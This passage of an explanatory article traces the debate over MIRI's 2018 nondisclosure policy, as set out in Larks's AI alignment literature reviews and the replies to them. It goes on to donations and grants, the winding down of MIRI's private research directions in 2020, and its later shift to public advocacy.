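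MIRI's large budget is a better argument against donating than its reserves are, but that argument depends almost entirely on the secrecy. A group that spends $4.8 million a year has to produce a lot to compare well on output per dollar. If MIRI had published several results as important as logical induction, the size of its budget would probably not have bothered Larks much.

### Two replies

The most detailed objections came a year later, after Larks repeated the argument more briefly in the 2019 edition and reported no significant change of mind. Ben Pace replied that he was not personally worried about MIRI abusing its secrecy. He had already called MIRI's policy sensible in a 2018 comment on Bensinger's post.

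Pace had supported donations to MIRI for years, although he didn't understand most of its technical papers, which he found interesting. He trusted MIRI because he had read a lot of its thinking about AI and found it coherent, and because it had recognised early that AI could threaten human survival. He had never relied on outside experts to check the research, and he doubted that they had done much checking before MIRI made it private. Most academics and companies had taken no interest. A few people, including Christiano, Stuart Armstrong and the independent researcher Wei Dai, had engaged with the work, but Christiano and Dai mostly said that they did not see why it would succeed. Pace thought that they were unlikely to become much more negative, and that MIRI had therefore lost little useful criticism by keeping its research private.

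He also thought Larks's less innocent explanations were unlikely, because MIRI had been careful about publishing even when it had real results. By his account, it spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. This is good evidence that MIRI did not invent its caution to hide a lack of progress. It is weaker evidence about the years after 2018, since a sincerely cautious group may also have nothing to release.

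Pace's other example was Soares's statement that the new research had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is roughly about how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons in the same way. Pace "definitely" trusted that Soares was telling the truth, but MIRI had not published the solution, so a donor who did not already trust Soares had no way to check.

Another commenter pointed out to Pace that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI and given it a substantial grant because of logical induction. Pace agreed, but recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier work, and said its support had not been a major factor for him. He did want MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years for this sort of reason. The commenter's point is strong because the evaluation depended on a result outsiders could read.

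Larks's 2019 edition gave another example, two critiques by academic philosophers of functional decision theory, MIRI's theory of how a rational agent should choose. Larks thought the philosophers were mostly wrong about the theory but had convincingly shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were arguing against. Larks suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academia. MIRI asked Larks to mention that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had recently accepted one of its papers on the subject, and Pace also cited this as a sign of progress, so both sides were still using public work to judge MIRI.

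A donor who does not know whether MIRI's secret research is good has reason to worry either way. If it is bad, the donation is wasted, and if it is good, the rest of the field cannot learn from it. Larks therefore had reason to worry in one paragraph that MIRI had no good research and to complain in the next that it was hiding its best research, though Pace made fun of this.

Larks and Pace disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Pace thought secrecy was currently "pretty bad" for public discussion, and said he would have found it much harder to rely on MIRI without its frank annual reports. In the latest, MIRI admitted that progress had been slower than expected. Pace found this somewhat reassuring, since a group trying to impress donors would have claimed that all was well. Larks gave it little weight either way, because he thought such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or salesy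 an organisation is. In a later discussion of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, Pace guessed that a research group should produce something others could build on within about five years. His trust in MIRI therefore had a time limit, though "Embedded Agency", a public explanation of the research, had recently strengthened it most.

Kosoy agreed that it was fair to judge alignment organisations only by their public output, but disagreed with what Larks seemed to imply, that a policy of nondisclosure should disqualify them. Kosoy argued that a donor could compare MIRI's published work with its whole budget and ignore the unpublished work. Kosoy likened disqualifying such organisations to the mistake of judging charities by their management overhead. Overhead brings no immediate benefit, but a charity with high overhead can still achieve more than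 one with none.

This seems right, and it avoids the dilemma. Donors would not reward secrecy, because secret work would earn no credit, but they would not punish it beyond withholding that credit. MIRI would still have done badly in 2018, when Larks found so little to count. It would have done better in 2019, when its researchers published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Larks called excellent. But ignoring secret research treats its value as zero, which is too harsh if the research is good and too generous if it makes powerful AI arrive sooner without making it safer.

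The policy did not directly affect Kosoy, who published most of this work and generally avoided research that seemed likely to increase risk. That makes things easier for donors, but Larks and Soares feared that this kind of avoidance would keep researchers away from important ideas.

In the later comment about MIRI's internal secrecy, Kosoy suspected MIRI of overconfidence in its ability to stay on course without outside criticism. Kosoy wanted more openness about management and high-level plans, though not necessarily about technical results. Without publishing any dangerous research, MIRI could have told donors how it chose its projects and when it planned to abandon them. Donors still would not have learned whether the mathematics was any good.

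## How the review was received and what became of MIRI's private research

Larks's review won first place, worth $999, in the Effective Altruism Forum's prize for December 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran the prize to encourage posts that inform readers instead of just trying to persuade them. The forum's three moderators chose the winners together with the three users who had the most points from other users' votes when the new forum opened. CEA praised Larks for explaining how to read the long post, hiding the conclusions so that readers could reach their own, and disclosing personal connections with the organisations. It thought readers could learn from the post even if they disagreed with some of it, but did not comment on whether Larks was right about secret research.

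LessWrong, where Larks had also posted the review, held a vote in early 2020 on the best posts of 2018. Pace announced the results in *2018 Review*. Larks's review came tenth among the twenty posts about AI and missed the top fifteen of all 75 posts. The exact rank means little, because only 59 of 430 eligible people voted, and most posts got votes from ten to twenty of them. According to *2018 Review*, moderately strong votes from two or three people could move a post about ten places in the full list.

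MIRI researchers wrote five of the nine AI posts that finished above Larks's. "Embedded Agents", the opening part of "Embedded Agency", came first overall. This is a little awkward for Larks, who had found so little from MIRI to count that year, but the two verdicts are compatible. Voters were choosing good posts, while Larks was comparing a year's research with a budget of millions. The voters came from a site friendly to MIRI, but they evidently still got a lot from what it did publish.

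Readers also praised later editions. Rohin Shah, whose weekly newsletter helped Larks find papers, looked forward to the review every year and said it showed how much the newsletter had missed. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised Larks for drawing conclusions about where the field was going and where donors might give, which is much harder than summarising a year of papers.

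### Donations and grants after the announcement

MIRI was raising money when the review came out. It collected $946,981 that winter, short of its second target of $1.2 million and well below the roughly $2.5 million it had raised a year earlier. The number of donors rose slightly, from 341 to 345, but the average gift fell from about $7,300 to about $2,700.

Secrecy may have put off some large donors, but there are other good explanations. The 2017 total owed a lot to the cryptocurrency boom, and by December 2018 bitcoin had lost about four-fifths of its peak value. A change in American tax law had also just reduced the number of people who could save tax by giving to charity. If the policy had driven away many ordinary donors, the number of donors would probably have fallen.

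Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, also continued its support, awarding about $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. It relied on a committee's votes to set the amounts and did not publish another review of MIRI's research like the one from 2016.

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and spends them on projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its *November 2018* (2018) report came out eight days after MIRI announced its policy. The fund gave MIRI $40,000, about 42% of the round, specifically for the new research directions. The report briefly explained that the fund's managers thought the research was one promising approach to alignment and that MIRI had said it could use more money. The managers had rushed the round to finish before the December giving season.

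The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report gave MIRI another $50,000 and a much longer explanation. The manager who wrote it was most impressed that MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when doing so brought neither money nor status. The manager took this as a sign of integrity and a reason to expect that MIRI would often be right even when its decisions looked strange from outside. The manager also cited logical induction, the quality of MIRI's programmers (including Edward Kmett, a leading Haskell developer), and support from other trusted funders such as Open Philanthropy. The grant was small because MIRI's finances were already solid, though the manager was unsure whether a team this good should get more anyway.

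Most of these are reasons to trust MIRI's people, which make fraud less likely but are weaker evidence that the private research was succeeding. The only research result among them, logical induction, was public and dated from 2016. Open Philanthropy's support rested largely on the same result, so a donor who counts both is partly double-counting.

In the December 2019 edition of the review, Larks wrote that many Bay Area funders try to find somebody brilliant who "gets it" and then back that person. Larks saw some merit in this but worried that the money would go to persuasive talkers and the funders' friends.

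In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, Helen Toner called MIRI "a challenging organization to evaluate" because its public work did not fit into an existing discipline, the case for it depended on guesses about how AI would develop, and much of its other work was now private. She still supported a grant of $100,000 because of the team's record, some good recent hires and the paper accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy*. The paper was a good sign that outside experts respected MIRI's work on decision theory, but it was not part of the private programme.

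In the same grant round, Matt Wage recommended $68,200 for Rethink Priorities, a research group, to study nuclear weapons and AI arms control. One of his reasons was that the group published its work, so it would be fairly clear whether the research was any good, and donors would find out sooner if they should stop paying for it. The fund gave up this advantage when it supported MIRI, which kept its research private.

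None of the three reports mentions anyone from the fund reading MIRI's private research. If a large donor became an insider in the way Larks had suggested, it did not say so to small donors in these reports.

### Larks's donations in 2019 and 2020

Larks did not give to MIRI again in any later edition of the review. In 2019 the reason was still MIRI's lack of disclosure. By 2020 the length of the wait was also a reason. Larks thought MIRI had good people and a good record, and that the little it released was strong, but could not support such a large organisation after many years without tangible evidence.

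The table shows how MIRI's finances and Larks's choices changed. From 2019, Larks calculated reserves more simply, dividing an organisation's money by its budget for the next year.

| Edition | MIRI's spending that year | MIRI's reserves | Where Larks planned to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.75m | 1.5 years | CHAI, GCRI |
| 2019 | $6.0m | 1.4 years | CHAI, GCRI, Ought, Long-Term Future Fund |
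| 2020 | $7.5m | 2.1 years | CHAI, Long-Term Future Fund, probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| 2021 | about $7.5m | 5.2 years | Long-Term Future Fund |

Larks announced a first donation to the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2019. The fund was a slightly odd choice for someone who would not fund MIRI, because it gave MIRI $100,000 in April 2020. Larks had hoped to reach small projects that individual donors could not find or pay for themselves, but three organisations (MIRI, Rethink Priorities and the careers charity 80,000 Hours) received 55% of that round.

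In the 2020 edition, Larks called grants like these a mild "tax" on donors who wanted to support small projects. Larks would have preferred the fund to exclude organisations big enough to run their own fundraising campaigns, because individual donors can evaluate those themselves. MIRI was big enough to run a campaign, but Larks had explained over the previous three years why donors could not evaluate it.

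Larks continued to praise the work that MIRI did publish, and picked out three forum posts in the 2020 edition. Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, which Larks thought was the first comparison of its kind. In "Cartesian Frames", Scott Garrabrant worked out a mathematical way to look at the same world under different divisions into an agent and its surroundings. Abram Demski described how a reasoner might change its probabilities by thinking, without new observations. But MIRI had spent $7.5 million that year, and many of its researchers published little or nothing.

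### MIRI gives up on its new directions

Within days of the 2020 edition, MIRI announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. The secrecy had mainly protected these projects. Most of MIRI's engineers left because of the wind-down.

Larks added a note to the review on Christmas Day, without time to think the news through. In it, Larks described the abandoned work as agent foundations, but made clear in the 2021 edition that it was the newer programme. Work on agent foundations continued, partly in public. In 2021 Garrabrant published a new method for working out which events come before others, an alternative to the causal diagrams researchers normally use, and Larks called the paper excellent.

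MIRI had reported in 2019 that progress was slower than expected, so the announcement was not a complete surprise. MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020, but this also paid for agent foundations, workshops and its other work.

It looks as though MIRI's researchers had not produced anything worth publishing, which was the simplest of the explanations for silence that Larks had listed in 2018. They may have had promising ideas that did not work out, as is common in research. The announcement is also evidence against deliberate deception, because MIRI had plenty of money and could have stayed quiet for longer. But it gave other researchers little to learn from, though a published failure can save someone else from trying the same thing. MIRI kept its policy after ending the projects, and at the end of 2021 Larks reported that most of its work was still private.

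Larks wrote that the news did not significantly change the review's assessment of MIRI, because Larks had never given MIRI much credit for the secret programme. This is the advantage of Kosoy's rule of ignoring unpublished work, since a donor who had trusted MIRI because of the new directions had more to reconsider.

MIRI's leaders became even more pessimistic. A staff member later said that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves. This seems broader than the 2020 verdict, which concerned particular projects. They were judging their own work, and other alignment researchers could still find the published mathematics useful.

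Yudkowsky still favored closed research. In a discussion published in 2021, he said he wanted a secret team of five good machine learning researchers to try out ideas that would probably fail. Larks did not understand this part and asked, "isn't that MIRI?"

### What secrecy was like inside MIRI

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, gave the account of internal secrecy that Kosoy found extreme. She published it in a long post in October 2021. She wrote that Soares was the executive whom researchers had to go through, and that he would put people with similar projects in touch.

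Taylor also said MIRI had discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, because serious public discussion of the question might make it arrive sooner. After she left, she published such forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were.

Her account is one person's memory of events at least four years earlier. She left before MIRI announced its policy, so she was describing the period in which the policy took shape, and practice may have changed afterwards. If she is right, the secrecy had a drawback that Soares did not list. Researchers who could not ask colleagues about their work would have lost some of the free discussion that he wanted privacy to allow. Even then, that loss may not be why the new directions failed.

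### The last edition and MIRI's return to the public

By the end of 2021, MIRI had about $30 million in cash and pledges, mostly from large gifts of cryptocurrency, and it did not run a fundraiser that year. It no longer needed small donors, so a donor who wanted to reward or punish its secrecy would have had little effect.

Larks had also become less transparent. In the 2021 edition, Larks warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation covered, because Larks had acquired many conflicts and could not disclose them all. Larks therefore described donating to the Long-Term Future Fund as a personal decision, not a recommendation. Some other organisations, which Larks did not name, had not disclosed enough for anyone to evaluate them. The fund's public disclosure had also been weak that year, but Larks had received enough information privately.

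This resembles the insider arrangement in the 2018 review, on a smaller scale. Larks had seen information that other donors had not, and told them it was adequate. They could not check this themselves, so they had to decide whether to trust Larks.

Larks also spent more and more time finding papers, which left less time to think about them. In the 2021 edition, Larks asked for a research assistant to email organisations, search their websites and fill in a spreadsheet. That edition appears to have been the last in the series.

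MIRI came to think that technical research was unlikely to solve alignment in time. In January 2024 it announced that it would focus on policy and public communication, and later that year it parted with its agent foundations team. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI. That December MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a $6 million target, and asked donors to support this public work.

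Anyone can read the book, so donors no longer face the problem Larks wrote about in 2018. But they still have to work out how much credit MIRI deserves for any change in public opinion, the same difficulty that kept most outreach out of Larks's reviews.
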